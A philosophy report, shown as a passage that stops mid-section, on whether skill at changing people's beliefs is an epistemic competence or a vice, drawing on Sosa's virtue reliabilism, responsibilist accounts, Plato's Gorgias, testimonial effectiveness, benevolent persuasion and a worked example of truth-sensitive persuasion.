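# Whether success at changing beliefs is an epistemic competence, and when it harms the community

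## What are epistemic competence, virtue and vice?

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, when a belief is justified, and what makes a person good or bad at finding things out. A speaker might be able to win over nearly every audience, whatever the claim. She might persuade a town meeting that the water in the local reservoir is safe to drink, and the next day persuade a meeting in the next town that water of exactly the same quality is dangerous. She may or may not believe what she says, and she may know a great deal about water or nothing.

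Her case raises two questions. The first is whether her ability is a competence in knowing, like good eyesight or careful reasoning, or in something else. The second is whether it can damage other people's knowledge, even if it does her no harm. Philosophers who study intellectual virtues and vices have terms for discussing both questions, but they disagree about what some of the main ones mean.

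### Reliability

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, a view called reliabilism. In the basic sense given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), a process is reliable if most of the beliefs it produces are true. If someone's memory produces a hundred beliefs about last week and ninety-five are true, its truth-ratio is 0.95. Reliabilists don't set an exact threshold for this ratio, but it can be below 1 and must be well above one half. Ordinary perception, memory and good reasoning meet the threshold, while wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation do not.

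Whether a belief is justified depends on what causes it, not only on whether a good argument for it exists. Suppose Arthur justifiably believes two things from which a third follows, but he believes the third only because he hopes it is true. His belief in the third is unjustified because he didn't base it on the other two.

A truth-ratio has to be measured over a class of cases, and it is hard to say which class. Suppose Smith looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. The process that produced this belief could be described as perception, as vision, or as recognising maples in good light, and each has its own truth-ratio. Epistemologists call this the generality problem and have not settled it, though there is some evidence that ordinary people, when asked how someone reached a belief, converge on the same descriptions, which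 are neither very broad nor very narrow. The same problem arises in assessing a speaker. Her speech may be a case of both "winning over audiences" and "winning over audiences on subjects she has studied", and the two could have very different truth-ratios.

Virtue reliabilism focuses on the person rather than the process. It holds that epistemic virtues are abilities that reliably produce true belief or knowledge. Eyesight and memory therefore count as virtues, although the word usually suggests traits like kindness. Ernest Sosa brought the idea into contemporary philosophy in a 1980 paper, "The Raft and the Pyramid". On Sosa's account, the stable disposition comes first, and particular beliefs are justified because they come from it. A year later, as *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* recounts, Sosa added the important qualification that the disposition has to lead to truth "given the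 subject's normal state and surroundings".

### The archer

Sosa's best-known illustration is an archer's shot at a target. The shot is accurate if it hits, adroit if it shows the archer's skill, and apt if it hits because of that skill. A beginner who hits the bullseye with both eyes closed has made an accurate shot that is not adroit, while an expert's adroit shot can still miss if a gust carries the arrow wide.

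A third term is needed because a shot can be both accurate and adroit and still succeed by luck. Greco repeats the standard case in a review of Sosa's *Epistemic Explanations*. An expert shoots well, an unexpected wind blows the arrow off course, and then another wind blows it back. The arrow hits the target, but the archer's skill does not explain the hit.

Sosa treats belief in the same way, with truth as the target. A belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if it shows intellectual competence, and apt if it is true because of that competence. On this view, knowledge is apt belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* gives an example analogous to the two gusts. Someone reads five past twelve on a usually dependable office clock and believes it. It is five past twelve, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Consulting a dependable clock is a competent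 way to tell the time, but the belief is not true because of that competence, so the person does not know the time.

Some philosophers deny that apt belief is enough for knowledge. In one example, Henry drives through a county where the locals have replaced nearly every barn with a convincing fake. He happens to look at the one real barn and believes that it is a barn. His eyes work well, so his belief seems apt, but Duncan Pritchard thinks it obvious that Henry does not know. Others deny that the belief is apt, and still others say that Henry does know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, experiments have found that people without philosophical training overwhelmingly agree that he knows.

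An attempt can be apt, judged by its own aim, even if its result is bad all things considered. In an interview with Marshall (2016), *The Virtue Epistemologists*, Sosa says that a hunter's shot may be outstanding as a shot and also be a horrible murder, if the hunter is an assassin and the prey is a person. A speech also has an aim, usually the audience's agreement, so it can be accurate, adroit and apt as an attempt to get agreement. The speaker in the opening case plainly has some competence, but it is an open question whether that competence has anything to do with truth.

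### Normal conditions

Sosa defines a competence as a disposition, based in the person, that would make success highly likely in appropriately normal conditions. An epistemic competence, then, is a stable disposition to reliably reach an epistemic good, usually true belief, in such conditions. A person can keep a competence when conditions prevent its use, as someone who can tell red from green still has that ability in the dark.

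Sosa divides a complete competence into skill, shape and situation. Greco illustrates this with a driver. The skill is what the driver has learned and keeps even while asleep. To be in proper shape, the driver has to be awake and sober. The proper situation is a sound road in decent weather. A good driver who skids on ice still has the skill but is in the wrong situation.

The conditions for exercising a competence have to hold, but they need not be secure. A fielder who makes a fine catch under floodlights deserves full credit, even if the power could easily have failed a second earlier. Sosa (2010) makes the same point about perception in *Replies to My Critics*. A belief is apt if it succeeds through a competence exercised in its proper conditions, however fragile those conditions are.

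The normal conditions for a competence need some limit, because otherwise almost any disposition would be a competence under conditions that happened to suit it. For Sosa, which conditions count depends partly on where a society values good performance. People care about seeing well while alert and in daylight, for example, so those conditions define good eyesight.

Other reliabilists have used normal conditions to deal with an awkward thought experiment in which a demon makes people's every perception an illusion. These people's perception nearly always misleads them, yet their beliefs seem as reasonable as anyone's. Jarrett Leplin and Peter Graham judge such a process by how well it works in normal conditions, where there are no demons. The idea is attractive, but reliabilists have yet to explain fully what "normal" means.

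A competence can also be reliable but narrow. Sosa points out that an archer who only ever shot from a foot away would hardly miss, but that this competence would be unimpressive. Someone who formed beliefs only about what was directly in front of them would have a similar record.

### Character and motive

For virtue responsibilists, by contrast, epistemic virtues are character traits, such as open-mindedness, intellectual courage and carefulness, that involve good epistemic motives. Being fair-minded makes someone a better person, at least in an intellectual sense, in a way that having eyesight, though useful, does not.

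Linda Zagzebski's *Virtues of the Mind* (1996) contains one of the most developed accounts of intellectual virtue. For Zagzebski, a virtue has a motivation component and a success component. Intellectually courageous people want the truth, and therefore keep to a belief or an inquiry when pressured to abandon it. They must also succeed at this reliably, since a person can want to have a virtue without having it. Each virtue has its own immediate end, such as giving real consideration to the merits of other people's views in the case of open-mindedness, but the same desire for truth and understanding underlies them all.

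Jason Baehr (2023) describes the responsibilist view that a person's intellectual character depends on how they are disposed towards ends such as knowledge, truth and understanding. In *The Inquiring Mind*, as quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book, Baehr defines an intellectual virtue as something that adds to its owner's personal intellectual worth because it involves a "positive psychological orientation toward epistemic goods", and he does not mention a success rate in the definition.

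James Montmarquet, another responsibilist, gives two reasons not to judge intellectual virtue by counting true beliefs. First, if we learned that a demon had rigged the world so that open-mindedness and care led people away from the truth, we would not at once decide that Galileo had been intellectually vicious. Second, Aristotle, Ptolemy, Galileo, Newton and Einstein seem more or less equally virtuous as inquirers, although they were not equally successful at reaching the truth. Montmarquet concludes that the virtues are the qualities a person who wanted the truth would want to have.

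The main objection to responsibilism is that some knowledge comes too easily to require a virtue of character. When the power fails at night, someone working late knows at once that the lighting has changed, without showing courage, fairness or care, and perhaps without any motive at all. This is a strong objection to responsibilist definitions of knowledge. It is much weaker against the claim that these traits are real excellences, which is all that some responsibilists need.

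The two camps are closer than their definitions suggest. Persistence and ingenuity often explain major scientific discoveries, while good eyesight rarely does, so a reliabilist who wants to know what gets people to the truth on hard questions has good reason to include character traits. The camps still disagree about cases where someone is reliable without having good motives, or the reverse, and the speaker may well be such a case. A reliabilist would first ask how often her ability leads to true beliefs, while a responsibilist would ask what she is trying to achieve when she speaks.

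Both camps have mostly focused on the beliefs of the person who has the virtue. In 2002 Jason Kawall objected that this overlooks virtues that help other people to know things, such as honesty and the willingness and ability to explain one's reasons clearly. Moral philosophers have long distinguished self-regarding virtues, such as prudence, from other-regarding ones, such as benevolence, and Kawall argued that intellectual virtues divide in the same way. Perceptual acuity, for example, is self-regarding because it helps its owner to know things. Kawall thought that someone with only self-regarding intellectual virtues could be a deficient epistemic agent as a member of a community.

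### Two ways to define a vice

An epistemic vice is a stable trait, attitude or disposition that is bad with respect to knowledge. Philosophers disagree about what makes it bad. Crerar (2018) reports that earlier accounts tended to identify epistemic vice with a disposition either to have bad epistemic motives or to produce bad epistemic effects.

An effects-vice is a trait that counts as a vice because of what it tends to produce, whatever its owner's motives. Hasty generalisation is an example. A man meets two rude waiters in a city and concludes that everyone who lives there is rude, and he often reasons this way. He would be glad to know the truth, but the habit keeps giving him false beliefs. A single unlucky mistake would not make a vice. Quassim Cassam's obstructivism defines intellectual vices by their effects, as traits that get in the way of knowledge.

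Epistemic malevolence, which is roughly hostility to knowledge or to someone else's having it, is a vice defined by motive. Heather Battaly did much of the early work of distinguishing kinds of epistemic vice, and Battaly's collection *Virtue and Vice, Moral and Epistemic* (2011) includes a theory of this one. An employee might want a rival to stay ignorant and keep feeding the rival false leads, but never succeed because the rival checks everything. The employee has a vice if we judge by motive, but the answer is less clear if we judge by effects, because it depends on whether such a trait would usually do damage even though this employee's efforts have failed.

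Whether the speaker has an epistemic vice can depend on which of these definitions we use. If she sincerely wants her audiences to know the truth but regularly leaves them with false beliefs, this counts against her on an account based on effects, but may not on one based on motives. On Crerar's own view, a vice can involve either motivation towards bad epistemic ends or an entrenched pattern of bad judgement, which a well-meaning person could have.

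### Persuasion

So far, this report has used "winning over an audience" as a loose term for persuasion. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, McKenna (2025) uses a more exact definition from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe. Persuading someone means intentionally changing their state of mind through communication, in circumstances that leave them some freedom.

Persuasion requires both success and intent. A speaker who tries to persuade and fails has not persuaded anyone. If a stranger on a train overhears a conversation about diet and gives up meat, the talkers have changed the stranger's mind but have not persuaded the stranger, because they did not intend to. McKenna adds that the change must be in the direction the speaker intended. A campaigner who argues for higher taxes and leaves the audience more opposed to them has influenced the audience but has not persuaded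 it.

The condition about freedom separates persuasion from coercion, indoctrination and manipulation, which can change what a person thinks or does by bypassing their freedom. A threat can coerce someone into going along with a claim, years of schooling that punishes every doubt can indoctrinate them, and a trick they never notice can manipulate them. The contrast is clearest with rational persuasion, in which one person changes their mind because of the reasons another gives. McKenna admits to having no theory of freedom, so the distinction is rough and some cases will be hard to classify.

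McKenna also notes that philosophers usually take persuasion to aim at beliefs, and sometimes at intentions, while psychologists talk about attitudes, meaning roughly a person's favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something. A car advertisement can make people like the car more without changing their beliefs about it. Beliefs matter most for questions about knowledge, and a measured shift in attitude does not always show that anyone's beliefs have changed.

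O'Keefe's definition does not mention truth. If the speaker meant to convince the people at both town meetings, and they were free to remain unconvinced, then she persuaded both audiences, even though at least one audience left with a false belief about its water.

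## Is being good at changing minds an epistemic competence?

Some philosophers' arguments imply that being good at changing minds is not an epistemic competence, because persuasion aims at changed beliefs rather than true ones. Others imply that it is, but only when the speaker already has the truth. A few philosophers go further and describe an intellectual virtue of influencing people, though only people who do so in the right way have it.

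### The orator and the doctor

The best-known argument that being good at changing minds is not an epistemic competence comes from Plato's dialogue *Gorgias*, written in the early fourth century BC. Gorgias, a famous teacher of rhetoric, boasts that he often visits patients with his brother, a doctor, and uses rhetoric alone to persuade them to accept medicine or surgery when the doctor cannot. He adds that if an orator and a doctor competed before a city's assembly for the post of public doctor, the orator would win.

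Socrates asks who is listening. The orator is more convincing than a doctor to a crowd that knows little about medicine, but he would hardly be more convincing to other doctors. So someone who does not know the subject is more convincing than someone who does, as long as the audience does not know it either. Gorgias has already conceded that persuasion can produce either knowledge or conviction without knowledge, and that speeches in courts and assemblies produce the latter. Nobody could teach a large crowd about such important matters in so short a time.

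Socrates then argues that rhetoric is a knack picked up by experience, not a craft. A doctor can explain what a treatment does and why the body needs it, while a pastry cook only knows what people enjoy. Yet if the two competed before a jury of children over who understood good food, the doctor would starve. In his analogy, rhetoric stands to justice as pastry-cooking stands to medicine.

This argument contains two complaints, that persuaders cannot explain what they do and that rhetoric aims at the wrong thing. The first is much weaker now that psychologists study persuasion. McKenna describes one of their models, the elaboration likelihood model, in which people who care about an issue and have time to think tend to weigh the merits of a message, while people who don't care much tend to use a quick rule, such as supporting whatever their party supports. A persuader who knows this can choose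 a method and say why it should work. But the second complaint still stands, because that explanation is about what moves an audience and need not involve any knowledge of medicine or water.

In Gorgias's story about his brother, the doctor, however, the patients presumably did well to take their medicine, because the doctor was right about it. Rhetoric got them to accept a truth that he knew but could not get across. Plato leaves some room for a better rhetoric. Later in the dialogue, Socrates describes an orator who would try to improve the citizens instead of pleasing them, though he doubts that anyone has ever seen one.

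### Good as a shot, good as a speech

The modern version of Plato's complaint starts from Sosa's point that a shot can be outstanding as a shot and still be a murder. Navarro and Pino explain in *The Boundaries of Gnoseology* that, for Sosa, assessing a shot as a shot is "sealed-off" from questions about the choice of target or the archer's motives.

*Can Performance Epistemology Explain Higher Epistemic Value?* connects this to a distinction the philosopher Peter Geach drew in 1956. Some adjectives only make sense relative to a kind of thing. A big mouse is not a big animal, and a shot can be good *as a shot* whether or not it was a good thing to do. Archery, cooking and thinking each have their own objective, and for Sosa the fundamental objective of thinking is truth.

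Persuasion has a different objective. *Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation* defines its simplest form, which it calls persuasion via trust, as one person saying that something is so and another believing it because the first said it. Like O'Keefe's definition, this one does not require the claim to be true. The paper also points out that a speaker can successfully answer an objection, by objective standards, and still fail to convince the objector.

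A small recent example comes from *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, in which three AI models discussed photographs of crops. One of the least accurate still got another to change its verdict 324 times.

A defender of persuasion could reply that the persuader needs to know a great deal, including what her listeners already believe, what worries them and whom they trust. In another dialogue, the *Phaedrus*, Plato has Socrates argue that even a speaker who wants to mislead people needs to know the truth, because misleading works by small steps between things that resemble each other. This is a fair point, and skilled persuaders may well have excellent epistemic competences for reading people. But those competences give the persuader true beliefs about her listeners without giving the listeners true beliefs about the reservoir.

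### Abilities that can be switched off

Horst's *Is Epistemic Competence a Skill?* gives another reason for saying no, although the paper is not about persuasion. Sosa and many other virtue epistemologists explain epistemic competences by comparing them to skills such as archery, chess and basketball. Horst thinks this comparison is a mistake, because people can knowingly disregard the standards of a skill without being any less skilled.

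Suppose you are playing chess against a very sore loser. You see a winning move, decide that winning isn't worth the drama, and play something else. You are still just as good at chess. Sosa has a similar example of a basketball player who accepts a vast sum to shoot from the far end of the court. The shot is bad basketball, but taking it may be quite rational, and it is no evidence that the player lacks skill.

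Belief is different. If someone offers you a vast sum to believe something that your evidence shows to be false, you can't simply believe it. Horst also gives the example of someone who begins the American election night of 2016 confident that Hillary Clinton will win, then sees results that gradually make it clear that Donald Trump has won. It might be pleasant to put off believing this until the morning, but anyone who managed to would show a serious failure of epistemic competence, whereas a chess player who throws a game shows no lack of skill at chess.

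Horst's explanation is that skills are only *conditionally* responsive to the relevant reasons. A chess player acts on the reasons for a good move only while she wants to win. Epistemic competence is *unconditionally* responsive, so a competent believer who has sufficient evidence that something is true normally believes it, without needing a separate desire for the truth. Horst compares this to kindness. If someone sees a stranger in need, could easily help and doesn't bother, we start to doubt that the person is kind. On this view, drink, distraction or a blind spot can interfere with someone's response to evidence, but such lapses count against the person's competence.

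The obvious objection is that people choose when to use their epistemic competences, since they decide which questions to look into. Horst accepts that they choose their questions, but denies that they choose how to respond to the evidence. If you give up on a question and then come across conclusive evidence, you will most likely form the belief anyway.

By this test persuasion is a skill. The speaker at the two town meetings could stay at home, or argue badly on purpose to help a friend on the other side, without losing any of her ability to persuade. Even when she tries her hardest, she decides what to say based on what will get this audience to agree. New evidence that the reservoir is contaminated need not change her speech unless the audience is likely to hear about it.

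However, this argument is limited, because Horst is discussing competences for forming and revising one's own beliefs. As with persuasion, people can choose not to run an experiment or search an archive, or can do so badly on purpose, yet these abilities plainly matter to knowledge. So persuasion is not an epistemic competence of the same kind as eyesight or good judgement, but it could still contribute to people's knowledge.

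Navarro and Pino offer one way that being good at changing minds could count as an epistemic competence. They agree with Sosa that one core kind of assessment concerns only how well a belief gets at the truth, but they think his comparison of believers to archers makes believing look too solitary. Two people who try to take the same shot get in each other's way, and any help reduces the archer's credit. But players in a football team can achieve something together. If some knowledge is more like a team's goal than an archer's hit, then a person who passes on the truth may be part of the achievement.

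### When the speaker is right

One competence that fits this picture is what Keith Raymond Harris calls testimonial effectiveness, the ability to produce true beliefs in an audience by telling people things, given that the speaker has the relevant true beliefs. Two engineers might both have tested the reservoir and know that the water is safe. One mumbles, hedges every sentence and uses terms that nobody in the hall understands, and most of the town goes home unsure. The other explains the same results clearly and with suitable confidence, and most of the town goes home believing them. The second engineer has more testimonial effectiveness, even though both know the same amount about water.

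Harris bases the condition "given that the speaker has the relevant true beliefs" on Goldman's treatment of reasoning. Deduction produces new beliefs from existing ones, so a person who starts from false premises will often reach false conclusions, however well she reasons. It would be unfair to blame her reasoning. Goldman therefore asks whether such a process is *conditionally* reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs from true beliefs. Harris assesses communication in the same way, so a person can be a highly effective testifier and be wrong about nearly everything.

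The speaker also needs a suitable audience. A teacher may give clear and compelling lectures to students who are looking at their phones, and a prejudiced audience may dismiss a well-informed witness. Harris does not count these failures against the speaker. Harris also leaves open how finely to divide the ability, which is a version of the generality problem, since someone may be very effective face to face and hopeless over video.

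Testimonial effectiveness has a good claim to be an epistemic competence. It is a person's stable ability, and it reliably produces true beliefs in fairly normal conditions. A community is worse off when its members can't convey what they know. Harris classes the lack of this ability as an outward-facing epistemic vice, one directed mainly at other people's beliefs.

But the condition leaves a gap, because testimonial effectiveness covers only cases where the speaker has a true belief. Suppose two speakers each convince 80 per cent of their listeners when they are right. When the first is wrong, she convinces only 20 per cent, because she always shows people her evidence and they notice that it is thin. When the second is wrong, he still convinces 80 per cent. They have the same testimonial effectiveness, but the second speaker's apparent ability to pass on truths is really an ability to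 pass on any belief, true or false.

Deduction arguably has the same problem. Valid reasoning takes people from false premises to false conclusions as easily as from truths to truths, yet it still counts as an epistemic competence. But persuasion differs in two ways. First, someone who reasons her way to an absurd conclusion can go back and reject a premise, whereas an audience that takes a speaker's word often can't see where the speaker's belief came from. Second, a speaker, unlike a process of reasoning, can know the truth and choose to pass on something else.

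Harris claims that testimonial effectiveness tends to benefit a community when the speaker also has the virtues that lead to true beliefs and is motivated to share those beliefs, not that it is enough by itself. So it counts as a competence at one stage in the spread of knowledge, and how much good it does depends on what happens earlier.

### Persuading people for their own good

Another approach builds the right aim into the ability itself. Campos (2023), in *Doing Good with Words*, argues that "benevolent persuasiveness" is an intellectual virtue. Simple persuasiveness is the ability to get someone to want something or accept an idea, while a benevolent persuader wants them to *understand*. Understanding takes more than knowledge, since someone can know from a mechanic that a faulty crankshaft caused a car to break down without knowing what a crankshaft does.

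Campos develops the idea through three opponents of slavery in eighteenth-century America. John Woolman, a Quaker shopkeeper from New Jersey, travelled through the South in 1757 and talked with slaveholders about their reasons for owning slaves. One told him that slavery rescued Africans from wretched conditions at home. Woolman replied that if compassion were the real motive, the Quakers should treat the Africans as guests. Another said that black people were descendants of Cain, whom God had marked for killing his brother. Woolman answered that, according to the Bible, only Noah's family had survived the flood, so Cain had no living descendants. By the end of 1758 he had persuaded a significant number of Quakers, many of whom agreed to a rule that treated members who kept trading slaves as offenders.

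Benjamin Lay, another Quaker, preferred to shock people. In 1738 he walked into a meeting dressed as a soldier and drove a sword through a Bible in which he had hidden a bladder of red juice, splashing the people nearby. John Adams, the second American president, employed only free workers and rarely spoke about slavery. Campos credits all three men with courage, honesty and some persuasiveness, but only Woolman with benevolent persuasiveness, because only he tried to lead people through the reasons.

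According to Campos, someone with this virtue is disposed to transmit understanding through speech. They see themselves as a member of a community of knowers, care about its common good and respond kindly when they think others lack understanding. People can fail to exercise the virtue if they have the wrong attitude to fellow members of the community, and they show an opposing vice if they have the wrong motives. One example is Voltaire's response to an essay on mind and body by Jean-Paul Marat, later a leader of the French Revolution. Voltaire may well have understood the subject better, but he ridiculed Marat instead of helping him to improve. Campos presents these features as typical of the virtue and its absence, not as a strict definition.

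Philosophers disagree about whether one person can transmit understanding to another. Campos notes that Linda Zagzebski thinks a teacher can only recreate the conditions in which a student may come to understand. Others think understanding can be transmitted if the listener already has the right concepts, as when one mechanic explains a breakdown to another. If Zagzebski is right, Woolman's achievement belonged partly to his listeners. But this is not a serious problem for Campos, because a person can be very good at helping others do something they have to do for themselves.

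A more serious difficulty is that a benevolent persuader can still be wrong. Campos's account deals with this by requiring a "surplus" of understanding, meaning that the persuader must grasp something the listener does not. A man who patiently explains a subject to a woman who is an expert in it lacks the virtue, because he has misjudged which of them understands it. This condition is sensible, but it is much like Harris's. The truth comes from the persuader's prior understanding, and benevolence affects what she does with it. It is also hard for persuaders to tell whether they meet the condition, because someone who is kindly and patiently spreading a mistake also thinks that others lack an understanding she has.

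Stephens (2023), in *Intellectual Charisma*, avoids this difficulty by looking at a different effect. On this account, people act with intellectual charisma when they influence someone else to act in a more intellectually virtuous way, such as by being more curious, more careful or more willing to persevere with a hard problem. The listener doesn't have to end up agreeing with anyone. A speaker who gets the town to ask for the test results may therefore have done better than one who gets it to accept the right answer.

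Stephens takes some of the methods from professional persuaders. Chris Voss, a former FBI hostage negotiator, describes using a slow, calm voice to get people to think more clearly. Robert Cialdini, a psychologist, has shown that people tend to return favours, go along with those they like and stay consistent with earlier commitments. Salespeople often use these tendencies against their customers' interests, but Stephens sees little reason why they couldn't also get someone to keep going with a difficult inquiry. Some experimental evidence suggests that mood affects thinking. In one study, medical students whom researchers had put in a good mood were quicker to identify which of six hypothetical patients was most likely to have lung cancer. But Stephens admits that effects are often small, that some well-known findings have failed to replicate, and that the evidence does not yet support confident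 claims about which kinds of influence improve thinking.

The definition is also somewhat too broad. Because it only mentions effects, it would cover someone who made others more careful by accident, or by being such a bad example that they resolved never to think like that. Stephens acknowledges this and says that anyone who wants to can add a requirement about intention or good motives. To have the full virtue, a person has to have this influence in enough situations, to a significant degree and "in the right way".

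Campos and Stephens make a reasonable case that some ways of influencing people are intellectual virtues, but neither treats success at changing beliefs as the test of the virtue. The speaker at the two town meetings would have to show that her audiences understood more, or thought better, after she spoke, and the number who agreed with her would not establish either.

### Persuading people with reasons

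Perhaps it is the method that matters. If a speaker changes people's minds only by giving them reasons, this looks much more like sharing knowledge than like a knack for pleasing crowds. McKenna sets out an account of rational persuasion by Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, on which one person, A, rationally persuades another, B, to adopt an attitude if four conditions hold:

1. A brings it about that B adopts the attitude.
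2. A does this only by giving B reasons for adopting it.
3. B adopts it because B recognises at least some of those reasons.
4. A intends all of this to happen.

The third condition rules out a kind of accident. Suppose A gives B several arguments for higher taxes. B finds them unconvincing, but they prompt B to do some reading, and B comes to favour higher taxes because of something in a book. A has given reasons and B has changed their mind, but not because of A's reasons.

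These conditions exclude threats and tricks but do not require the attitude to be correct. An engineer might honestly cite last month's test results as a reason to think the water is safe, and the town might believe her because of those results, even though a pipe had cracked the day before. The conditions also do not require A to give *all* the relevant reasons. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes a persuader who sincerely believes her claim and argues for it with true premises, but withholds a fact because the listener might take it as evidence against her.

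McKenna raises a different problem, which is that either the persuader's method or the listener's change of mind can be rational without the other being so. For example, a film might show what happens in factory farms, with hardly any narration and no stated argument. On some accounts, its makers are not engaged in rational persuasion. But a viewer who concludes from the footage that factory farming is wrong is responding to good reasons, just as much as someone who reads an argument with numbered premises.

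Framing can work similarly. Someone might ignore the evidence on climate change because they associate the subject with hostility to business. If a speaker presents climate change as an opportunity for companies to innovate, this may let the person consider the evidence properly. McKenna thinks the resulting change of mind is rational because it rests on the evidence, even though the framing made it possible.

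Neil Levy extends the point to some "nudges", which are changes to how a choice is set up. Automatically enrolling new staff in a pension scheme works as an implicit recommendation, and staff who have reason to trust their employer have some reason to follow it. McKenna agrees about pensions but doubts that all nudges are like this. For example, a picture of a fly in a urinal is meant to improve men's aim, but it doesn't give them evidence of anything.

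A speaker can also lay out arguments and data plainly, and a listener may accept the conclusion only because it suits their politics. So the style of a speech is a poor guide to whether it spreads knowledge. McKenna allows that people who deliberately work through a wide range of reasons are more likely to understand an issue than people who respond to a frame or a nudge. But a rational change of mind can lead to a false belief, since reasonable people sometimes have misleading evidence.

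### Persuasion that works better for the truth

Knowing how often a speaker or a method succeeds is useful, but we also need to know whether it succeeds more often when the claim is true than when it is false, and that comparison seems to be missing from all this.

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander drew a distinction of this kind in his 2017 Slate Star Codex essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*. He was responding to writers who thought that facts no longer persuade people and that those with the facts should tell more engaging stories instead. But anyone can follow this advice. A health institute can make a moving documentary about a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a man who got cancer from asbestos and was saved by research the company paid for. If both filmmakers are skilled, Alexander expects the films to be about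 equally convincing, whatever the facts are.

Alexander calls methods like this "symmetric weapons", along with rhetoric and violence. Logical debate is an "asymmetric weapon" because, under good conditions, the side that is right can produce better evidence and cite more experts. But Alexander acknowledges that debate is slow, doesn't scale, and only works between people who are willing to listen, and that the ideal conditions may never occur. LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* defines the term more broadly, as a weapon that is inherently more powerful for one side of a conflict. That definition would also cover a method that worked better for lies, so a narrower term is useful. Truth-sensitive persuasion is persuasion that succeeds more often for true claims than for false ones.

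Researchers can test whether a method is truth-sensitive. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* reports an experiment on statements about the climate. Name-calling and "thought-terminating clichés", which are stock phrases that shut down discussion, reduced agreement more than any other technique. Some techniques also affected agreement with correct and incorrect statements differently, so we can't assume that every rhetorical device serves both equally.

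A simple calculation shows why the comparison matters. The numbers that follow are an illustration and do not come from any experiment. Suppose that a speaker makes a series of attempts to convince people who have no view on the matter, and that a failed attempt leaves them with no view. Let *t* be the share of the speaker's claims that are true, *s*₁ the success rate for true claims and *s*₀ the success rate for false ones. Count each new true belief as +1 and each new false belief as −1. The average result per attempt is then:

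*t* · *s*₁ − (1 − *t*) · *s*₀

Both speakers have a success rate of 0.8 for true claims. For false claims, the first speaker's rate is also 0.8, while the second's is 0.3.

| Share of claims that are true | First speaker: success rate | First speaker: net true beliefs per attempt | Second speaker: success rate | Second speaker: net true beliefs per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | +0.64 | 75% | +0.69 |
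| 0.5 | 80% | 0 | 55% | +0.25 |
| 0.2 | 80% | −0.48 | 40% | −0.08 |

The first speaker's success rate is always 80 per cent, but the effect on the audience ranges from very good to very bad. When half the claims are true, the second speaker looks much less persuasive, with a success rate of 55 per cent, but leaves people better informed.

Reliabilists judge a process by the proportion of true beliefs among those it produces. For the first speaker, this proportion always equals the share of her claims that are true. If half of her claims are true, then half of the beliefs she produces are true, and halving both of her success rates would not change this. Her persuasiveness therefore adds nothing to the reliability of what she passes on. The second speaker's persuasiveness does increase reliability. When half of his claims are true, he produces 40 true beliefs and 15 false ones in every hundred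 attempts, so about 73 per cent of the beliefs he produces are true.

Becoming more persuasive can also make matters worse. If only a fifth of the first speaker's claims are true and she raises both her success rates from 0.8 to 0.9, her net result falls from −0.48 to −0.54, although someone who measured only her success would think she had improved.

Truth-sensitivity is not always enough to make the result positive. That requires *t* to be greater than *s*₀ / (*s*₀ + *s*₁), which is 0.5 for the first speaker and about 0.27 for the second. Below his threshold, even the second speaker does more harm than good, because he has so many false claims to succeed with. The calculation also treats true and false beliefs as equally important, which they often are not. A false belief that contaminated water is safe may matter far more than several true beliefs about the reservoir's history. And if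 the listeners already have beliefs, the formula leaves out the harm of failing to correct a mistake.

A speaker's truth-sensitivity may be due to his audience rather than to him. Suppose the second speaker does worse with false claims only because his listeners are well informed and catch his mistakes. With listeners who couldn't check anything, his success rate for false claims might rise to 0.8 as well. A competence in Sosa's sense is a disposition based in the person who has it, so here the credit would go to the listeners. It would be different if he always showed his evidence, said how sure he was and gave up claims he couldn't support. He would be making his own false claims harder to believe, and some of this effect should last even with an audience that knew very little. Gorgias's orator does nothing like this, and he beats the doctor only when there are no other doctors in the audience.

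## Can a capacity that gives its owner knowledge be an epistemic vice?

Gorgias's orator knows little about medicine, but some people who mislead others know a great deal. Suppose a con artist goes door to door in a town with safe tap water, selling filters that do nothing. He notices a pushchair in one hallway and pill bottles in another. Within a minute or two he can usually tell who worries about their health, who trusts a uniform and who will want to ring a relative before buying. He has also read the reservoir's test results, so he can explain them away if anyone brings them up. By the evening he has learned a lot about the town, and thirty households wrongly believe that their water is making them ill.

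He is plainly a bad man, but it is less clear that he has an epistemic vice, since he is good at finding things out. The answer depends partly on whether we judge vices by their effects or by the motives behind them, and at least as much on whose knowledge we count.

### Counting the effects

Julia Driver thinks a trait's quality depends on its actual consequences, not its owner's intentions. According to *Against obstructivism* (Dolin 2025), Driver counts a character trait as an intellectual vice if it systematically produces mostly false beliefs, where "systematically" means on a large scale in the actual world. Narrow-mindedness would therefore still be an intellectual vice if it happened to lead a few people to the truth, just as cruelty would still be a moral vice if a few cruel people happened to do more good than harm.

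The con artist does very well by this standard if only his own beliefs count, and he may still do well if everyone's do. Suppose he learns ten truths about each householder and leaves them with two false beliefs, that the water is dangerous and that the filter works. His visits then produce five true beliefs for every false one.

A defender of Driver could reply that the seller has two separate traits: perceptiveness, a virtue that gives him true beliefs, and dishonesty, a vice that gives his customers false ones. This seems right, but it brings back the generality problem. He studies people only to find out which lie will work on them, so we can also describe him as having a single stable disposition to study people in order to cheat them. That disposition gives him mostly true beliefs.

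Quassim Cassam's obstructivism covers more kinds of damage. In *The Anatomy of Vice*, Cassam points out that people gain, keep and share knowledge, and that a vice can get in the way of any of these. One example comes from Thomas Ricks's history of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. General Eric Shinseki argued that it would take at least 300,000 troops to pacify the country, but Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, thought he knew better and wanted fewer than 40,000. If Ricks is right, Rumsfeld's arrogance stopped him from gaining knowledge that was available to him. A gullible intelligence analyst might lose knowledge by giving up a true and justified belief because an obviously untrustworthy source contradicts it. An expert can fail to share knowledge by being so arrogant, obscure or long-winded that nobody listens.

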